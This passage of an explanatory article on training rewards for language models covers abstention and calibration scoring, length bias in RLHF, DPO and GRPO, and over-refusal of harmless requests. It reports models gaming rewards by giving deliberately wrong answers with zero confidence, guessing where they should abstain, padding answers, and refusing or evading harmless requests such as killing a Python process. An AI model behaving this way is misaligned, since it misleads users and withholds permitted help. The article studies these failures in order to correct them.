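| Model | UMWP | Altered competition problems | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% |
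| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% |

The three larger models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems with little loss of accuracy on MATH-500. Accuracy fell more on some other tests. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on school mathematics, and three models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data. Raising the share to 50% cut Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%.

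Abstention also rose on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate went from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had begun to abstain on every factual question would also have scored 99%.

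Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the problem variants o3-mini wrote for training and judged about 87% valid, so the training probably rewarded some abstention on problems that still had an answer.

The experiment also differs from the birthday example, where a right answer exists but the model doesn't know it. A model trained only on solvable problems may reasonably learn that every problem has a solution. Still, the study shows that rewarding only correct answers can reduce abstention even without biased raters, and that the mix of questions matters as well as the scoring rule.

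### Rewards that make honest confidence the best policy

A model can give its best answer with a percentage for how confident it is, instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". Users can then decide how much confidence they need. For this to work, training must reward the model most for stating its true chance of being right. A rule that does this is called a proper scoring rule. One example is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

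Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual point for a right answer. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r = c − (q − c)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q²

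Multiplying out the brackets gives 2pq − q², which is the same as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term penalises the model for stating a confidence q that differs from p, its chance of being right, and is zero only when q = p. If the chance of being right is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, stating 100% scores 0.40, and stating 50% scores 0.45. When q = p, the expected score is p², which grows with p, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

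Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, proved a general link between rewards like this one and Kalai's penalty. If a tester draws the threshold t at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)), and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence q is above t, then a right answer earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one −q², which are exactly Damani's rewards. Training with the Brier score therefore amounts to giving the model Kalai's test across all thresholds.

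Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The table compares the starting model with one trained on correctness alone and one trained with the Brier term. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points, and the last two columns are averages over six data sets the models hadn't trained on.

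| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

For the model trained on correctness alone, accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 100%, which means its stated confidence was 100% for practically every answer. Its ECE was lower than the starting model's only because it got more answers right. The Brier term removed nearly all of the miscalibration and lowered accuracy by less than a point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it reduced ECE from 26 points to 10, with accuracy of about 73% in both cases.

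The model trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a percentage, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 9 points. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 37 points to 34.

The trained model's ECE on unfamiliar data was still high, at 21 points, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. It had learned much of its caution from HotpotQA, and only part of that carried over to the unfamiliar data.

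### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a different proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score. The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and the slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero exactly when q = p. The logarithmic score punishes extreme mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would cost an infinite amount, so the researchers limited how close to 0 or 1 the confidence could count as being.

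Llama 3 8B Instruct first wrote an answer and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Training rewarded only the confidence rating. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 34.6 points to 2.3, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The AUC rose from 59% to 86%, so the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better. PPO-M and PPO-C, tested for comparison, left the ECE above 32 points.

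A small classifier using the model's internal activations had an even lower ECE, 1.9 points, although its AUC was slightly lower at 82%. So the untrained model already had information about which of its answers were reliable, but it had not been rewarded for reporting it.

The model trained on TriviaQA had mixed results on new kinds of questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its ECE fell from 44.8 points before training to 11.5 after. On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations, its ECE didn't improve (28.2 points before and 29.3 after), but its AUC rose from 54% to 64%. This means the model got better at ranking its CommonsenseQA answers by reliability, but its stated confidence was still too far from its accuracy.

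### When a confidence reward pays for wrong answers

Bani-Harouni and colleagues had good reason to keep the answers fixed. A scoring rule on its own rewards a model for accurately predicting whether its answer is right, which is easiest when the answer is certain to be wrong. Under the Brier score alone, a model that has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence loses 0.21 points on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing.

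Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Adding a point for correctness prevents it only if the point is large enough compared with the confidence term. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier term to stress calibration:

r = c − 2(q − c)²

An honest model's expected score is now p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. At p = 0.4, its best answer has an expected score of −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The scoring rule is still proper, in the sense that stating the true confidence is best for any given answer, but the model can score higher by choosing a worse answer.

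Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with several rewards to test whether the model would learn to exploit this loophole. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
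| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary Brier combination left accuracy almost unchanged. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, as the calculation predicts, because the model more often had less than a 50% chance of answering them correctly. With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving right answers altogether.

Some of the lost accuracy doesn't hurt users. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which the test counts as wrong but Kalai's scheme would count as an abstention. The doubled Brier term has the same break-even point as a penalty of 1 point, 50%. But the reward is the same for "Unknown" and a false answer if the model states 0% confidence in both.

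Training can also overshoot the break-even point. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled Brier term drove accuracy to practically zero. Training on correctness alone reached 53% on the easy problems, so some of them must have been well worth attempting. The model probably learned to give up early in training, when it was still getting most problems wrong, and then attempted too few to discover that answering would now earn more reward. On BigMath, another maths set, the same reward did almost no harm. A model therefore won't necessarily exploit a loophole in the reward, but a developer can avoid the risk by keeping the Brier term no larger than the point for correctness.

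Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that have no such loophole but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The models mostly erred in the direction that the reward penalised less. Two rewards that both make honesty optimal in theory may still produce different behaviour, because real training stops short of the optimum.

### How often do current models guess?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. It tests what models can recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, maintains it and publishes three main figures:

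- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. The rest of those are abstentions and partial answers.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer costs 1 point, as in Kalai's scheme with t = 0.5.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 65.4%. But Fable 5.1 also guessed more. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly, compared with 22.0% for Fable 5. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so both models had a net score of about 43.

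Accuracy counts only correct answers, so a model can lead on it while guessing too often. On the same version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the net score by 44 to 43, according to Artificial Analysis, although Claude models had the three highest accuracy figures. Astra's accuracy can't have been above 65%, so it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly.

Whether a model guesses too often also depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer had lost 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would have scored about −1 for Fable 5 and about −4 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the more accurate model, would then have been the worse choice. A model told of the larger penalty might have abstained more, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state it.

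The October 2026 version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right (21% of the total), and this share is its hallucination rate. When it gives an answer, it is wrong about 13% of the time.

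Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. When they can't answer correctly, they almost always abstain or give a partial answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On the older version of the test, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question, so the rate is a poor measure of how useful its answers are.

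The hallucination rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly, and another answers 20% correctly and 20% wrongly. The first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second only 25%, yet the second gives twice as many false answers. A user choosing between them needs both the hallucination rate and the share of all questions answered wrongly.

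These figures measure recall, and a chatbot that can search the web may look up many of the answers. But when a search finds nothing useful, a model trained under the usual scoring still has more to gain from guessing than from saying "I don't know".

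## Why do answers get longer?

A verbose answer can be correct in every detail and still waste the reader's time, like the reply that tabulates nine signals before giving the `kill` command. It also costs the developer money, because a model is more expensive to run when it writes more tokens.

Even a slight preference for length can make answers much longer. Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 words and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 words. The reward rises by 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that an answer 100 words longer than its rival wins 55% of the time. At the exact solution for RLHF, the average length grows by

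(reward per word) × (variance of length) / β

With β = 0.05, the average answer grows by 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 100 words, to 300. Only about 2% of the starting model's answers were at least that long.

### How much PPO gained from length alone

Early RLHF researchers saw answers grow during training and mostly dismissed it as an artefact of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement came from length. They trained Llama 7B on three sets of preferences:

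- WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions.
- Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has no judge. A model writes the losing answer on purpose, for instance under an instruction to be unhelpful.

Win rates in the table are against the model before PPO, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models.

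| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins. That comparison is shaky because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so they repeated it with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then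 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit and could not grow much.

The last row of the table comes from a test in which the researchers discarded the reward model and used the formula

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the data set. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. The formula takes no account of what the answer says, yet it produced nearly the same win rates as the learned reward model.

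The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the selected answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than the length-only policy's but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also made answers longer and lowered win rates on those two data sets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by adding description. Rewarding length seems to have improved the answers somewhat, and the learned reward models added little beyond that.

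The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would match 56% of the choices in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. To see how this small imbalance led to such a strong correlation, the researchers tracked individual pairs while the reward models trained. The models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs and became confident mainly for those in which the longer answer had won. Most of the confident mistakes were on pairs in which the longer answer had lost. Length is easy for a reward model to detect, and these models learned few other patterns as firmly.

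Singhal and colleagues then tried to remove the bias, but no method worked on all three data sets. One method discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this cut the policy's answers to 148 tokens, below the starting length, and they beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model was then right on only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Another method, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, stopped PPO from learning on WebGPT and Stack.

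### The same effect in DPO

DPO uses an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), instead of a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. This reward rises as the policy makes an answer more probable than it was before DPO training. If longer answers win slightly more of the comparisons in the training data, the policy can reduce its loss by making long answers more probable in general.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Winning answers averaged 79.6 tokens and losing ones 75.7 in Anthropic's collection of rated conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a collection of Reddit post summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those it had trained on. They were longest when β was small, as the bell-curve calculation predicts.

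Park and colleagues' correction subtracts α points of reward for every token, where |y| is the length of answer y:

maximise  E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Solving this for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, gives the loss

−log σ( β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)] + α|winner| − α|loser| )

The plus sign in front of the winner's length works against long winners, though it may look like a bonus for them. When the winner is longer, the added term already accounts for part of its win, so the policy has less to learn from the pair.

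Suppose α is 0.01 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, the policy equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the length term, a pair gets a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, if the longer answer won, and σ(1), or 0.73, if the shorter answer won, which is 2.7 times as much.

With this loss, answers stayed much closer to their original length. At the same β, win rates judged by GPT-4 didn't change significantly, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Raising β can also shorten answers, but it limits every other change too. Among models with the same average answer length, those trained with a small β and the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on conversations and nearly 15% higher on summaries than those trained with a large β alone.

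### A bug-like cause in training on verifiable rewards

Answers can also grow longer when training involves no preferences. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and its answers became steadily longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this growth to a division in the training loss, though many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

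GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

It then divides the advantage by the answer's length and applies the result to every token. Say a group contains two right answers, which score 1, and two wrong ones, which score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000.

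| | 100 tokens, wrong | 1,000 tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −1 | −1 |
| Push on each token, with the division | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Push on each token, without it | −1 | −1 |

With the division, training pushes down each token of the long answer only a tenth as hard. Both answers are equally wrong, but the short one loses probability faster, so long answers make up a growing share of the model's mistakes. A model that is usually wrong will therefore tend towards longer answers. When answers are right, the tokens of a short one get the larger boost, so a model that is usually right will tend towards shorter answers.

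Preferences do not cause this effect, because nobody compares the answers and the automatic check gives a right answer the same score whatever its length. Removing the division fixes the problem, but better raters or a fairer reward model would change nothing.

Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics using each method. Answers grew under both while scores were improving. Once the improvement slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers ended up much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy didn't fall. Some of the extra length in reasoning models is therefore useful working, and some comes from the loss function.

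Other researchers agree about the mechanism but differ on how much it matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method also produced longer answers when it learned from both right and wrong attempts than when it learned from right ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO as long as right and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related method that uses the probability of the whole answer.

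Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO code of five open-source projects, although the published formula for PPO doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Singhal and colleagues used one of these projects, TRL, so a little of the growth they measured may have come from the code. It can't have been the main cause on Stack, where balancing the preference data was enough to make answers shorter.

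### Benchmarks that rewarded length

For some time, developers also had a reason to want longer answers, because these scored better on AlpacaEval, a popular test of chat models. The test uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is how often the tested model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily raise this score by asking a model for more detail. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. Telling it to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that an older GPT-4 scored without such an instruction.

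Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits this formula to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ( model + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction )

The first term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the last accounts for differences in instruction difficulty. In the middle term, φ measures how strongly the length of that model's answers affects the judge's preference, and the tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The baseline then scored 41.9% when concise and 51.6% when detailed.

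The older GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20 places in the new ranking, while open models trained with RLHF lost the most. The ranking's correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.07).

Votes on Chatbot Arena also favoured longer answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site, added length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind the site's ranking, so that it estimated their effects alongside each chatbot's strength. It measured the difference in length between two answers as a proportion of their combined length, since 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th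 and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

Both adjustments underrate models whose answers are better because they explain their reasoning at greater length, a weakness LMSYS acknowledges. Length-controlled scores are good for detecting padding, but developers can't use them to determine how long answers should be.

### When length is worth having

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that a correction for length should depend on the question. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of black holes probably wants several paragraphs, while someone who asks for a command wants one line. Earlier methods push the influence of length towards zero for every question, which is why they lowered accuracy where annotators had chosen the longer answer.

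Their reward model, ALBM, gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. The training loss penalises any correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens. A third component reads only the question and decides how much the length score should count:

reward = quality + weight(question) × length score

The table compares ALBM with an ordinary reward model and two earlier corrections, all trained on WebGPT. Balancing is Singhal's method of discarding pairs. ODIN, like ALBM, splits the reward into quality and length, but it discards the length part. The next two columns show how often each reward model disagreed with the annotators, depending on which answer the annotators had chosen. The last column shows the average length of a policy's answers after PPO. The average before PPO was 198.

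| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors when the longer answer won | Length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balancing | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM policy's answers won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy's and lost 28%, even though they were shorter. The balanced policy's answers were the shortest, but they won only 25% and lost 45%, so making answers as short as possible was the wrong goal on these questions.

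The evidence that ALBM identifies which questions need long answers is weaker. Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" whenever the annotator preferred the longer answer, even if only for its length. The accuracy gain also disappeared in some other tests. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, ALBM scored 63.3% and the ordinary reward model scored 64.5%.

### Two recent corrections

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) treat length bias as a causal question by asking whether the reward would change if the same content took fewer words. Ordinary preference data can't answer this, because longer answers usually differ in content as well. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers to change their length but keep their meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. They also had it produce rewrites of the same length with worse content,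 for example by removing details.

They used the first kind to diagnose a reward model. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, replaced one answer at a time with a rewrite of a different length, and checked whether the reward model changed its choice. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of the rewrites changed its choice. The researchers had picked pairs in which bias was likely, so this figure can't be applied to all preferences.

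Then they retrained the reward model on the pairs that had flipped, with the preferred answer reversed, and on rewrites of the second kind. They used it with PPO to train a policy based on OpenLLaMA 3B. Compared with a policy trained on the original reward model, the new policy gave shorter answers on AlpacaEval (an average length of 1,118, down from 2,048) and had a higher length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat (37%, up from 19%). Its ordinary win rate, which isn't adjusted for length, was also higher (33%, up from 28%).

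The excess length in this experiment came from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, which raised the average from 1,385 to 2,061. Ordinary PPO left the average almost unchanged, while PPO with the corrected reward reduced it. The reward models were weak, with about 50% accuracy on RewardBench, roughly what guessing would give. When people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model scored it higher 25% of the time and the corrected one 49%. Kim and colleagues had largely removed the model's length bias, but it still wasn't good at identifying when a short answer was better.

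Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, question many earlier methods' assumption that every extra token adds the same amount of undeserved reward. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long answers.

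The right correction depends on how the bias changes with length. Suppose the bias adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens would take 3 points from a 300-token answer that had gained only 1. Some newer reward models overcorrect in this general way, marking down padded but correct solutions.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to fit people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. They alternated between training the two models so that the network could detect any remaining bias. They then used the corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

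| Policy and reward model | Answer length in tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 254 | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, corrected | 174 | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 267 | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, corrected | 189 | 61.6% | 59.5% |

Answers became about 30% shorter, and the judge liked them slightly more. The Qwen reward model's accuracy stayed at about 70% overall, but it rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where the shorter answer had won and fell from 81% to 74% on the others. Zhao and colleagues accept that some of this loss may be real, since people often have good reason to prefer detail and the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. ALBM allows for a nonzero correlation, but neither team's main results include it, so it isn't clear which approach works best.

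### Are current models still too long, and do users mind?

Answer length now differs greatly between models. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some asked for a single fact, some for a one-line command, and some were too vague to answer, such as "help". They wrote the shortest sufficient reply to each prompt and counted the extra characters in each model's reply. For example, if the shortest reply is the 12-character command `kill -9 1234`, a 500-character reply has an excess of 488.

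The median excess varied about tenfold between models. On vague prompts, models often guessed what the user wanted instead of asking, and when asked for a command, they added explanations and formatting. The measure shows that many models write more than the minimum, but it counts every extra character as waste, even a useful warning that `kill -9` gives a program no chance to save its data.

*PersonaChatBench* (October 2026) reported on conversations between newer models and simulated users with different needs. Median first replies ranged from 43 to 57 words for five of the six OpenAI models, and from 69 to 178 words for the 13 models from other developers. Modern training evidently does not have to produce long answers.

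People who compare answers side by side still tend to choose the longer one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices between two replies, which they occasionally saw during their own conversations on the company's chat platform. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also favoured replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. As with the Chatbot Arena votes, the longer replies may simply have been better.

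An average also hides differences between people. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of answers from 21 models. In written comments, some participants asked for longer answers and others for shorter ones. Those who wanted longer answers gave length more weight in their ratings than those who wanted shorter ones, so both groups seem to have meant what they wrote. However, the ratings date from late 2023 and the median answer had only 57 words, so we can't infer from them how many people find today's longest answers excessive.

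People can prefer long answers without reading them in full. In a small study of health questions, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants more often reported scanning long answers for the relevant parts, yet when asked, they tended to say they valued the length. A rating would record their approval but not how much they had skipped.

Long answers may also be harder to learn from. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even among replies of the same length. The study did not vary length experimentally, so more confused students may have received longer replies. *MemUse* (2026) found that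 when users referred back to earlier topics, long replies were associated with higher satisfaction if they addressed the user's situation and lower satisfaction if they were generic.

Asking for a short answer doesn't always work. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often failed to follow explicit length instructions, and proposed a reward model that treats these instructions separately from preferences about content. In *PersonaChatBench*, when a simulated user needed concise replies or wanted the answer first, OpenAI's models received 98% of the available credit and other models received 77%. An OpenAI model played the users and judged the replies, so bias towards OpenAI's models may explain part of the gap.

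## Why do models refuse harmless requests?

Refusing can be the best choice for a model that can't tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose helping with a harmless request earns 1 point, helping with a harmful one costs 10, and refusing earns 0. If h is the chance that the request is harmful, answering earns on average

(1 − h) − 10h = 1 − 11h

The average score for answering is above zero only when h, the chance of harm, is below 1/11, or about 9%. At a 10% chance of harm, answering loses 0.1 points on average, so a model that maximises its score will refuse, even though nine out of ten such requests are harmless. Kalai's penalty for wrong answers works the same way, except that it leads a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, rather than to withhold one it could give.

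The number of needless refusals also depends on how well the model can distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. If 10 out of 100 requests are harmful, a model that can't distinguish them at all refuses all 100, 90 of them needlessly, and scores 0 points. A model that correctly identifies 80 requests as certainly harmless answers those and refuses the other 20, so it scores 80 points and makes only 10 needless refusals.

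A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process has either misjudged the request or never learned to tell harmless uses of "kill" from harmful ones. A high penalty for harm doesn't explain the refusal, because the chance of harm is practically zero and the model loses the reward for a helpful answer. Training can easily fail to teach the distinction. If every prompt containing "kill" in the safety data is harmful, a model that refuses them all gets a perfect score, and nothing in the data penalises it for refusing the Python question too.

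### Raters rewarded evasive answers

The earliest detailed account is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It reports that many of Anthropic's early RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

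Anthropic's researchers blamed the way they had collected the data. Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with the model. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which training then treated as the worse answer. The conversation continued from the answer they had picked, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The model could therefore learn from the data what to avoid, but very little about what to do instead.

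A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on harmlessness, and refusing is much easier to learn than being helpful. The training scores fit this explanation. On the provocative prompts, the policy's answers scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still unremarkable. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

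Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the same assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. For the new study, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

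Evasion becomes over-refusal only when it spreads from harmful requests to harmless ones. Neither paper measured how often that happened or repeated the training with only the raters' instructions changed. Their explanation is plausible and comes from the people who had the data, but it was proposed after the fact.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's released preference data. Some models learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, some only from the harmlessness ones, and some from both. They then gave the models pairs of answers to prompts from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for contrast, harmful ones. In each pair, one answer helped and the other refused.

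| Training data | Preferred helping on harmless prompts | Preferred refusing on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

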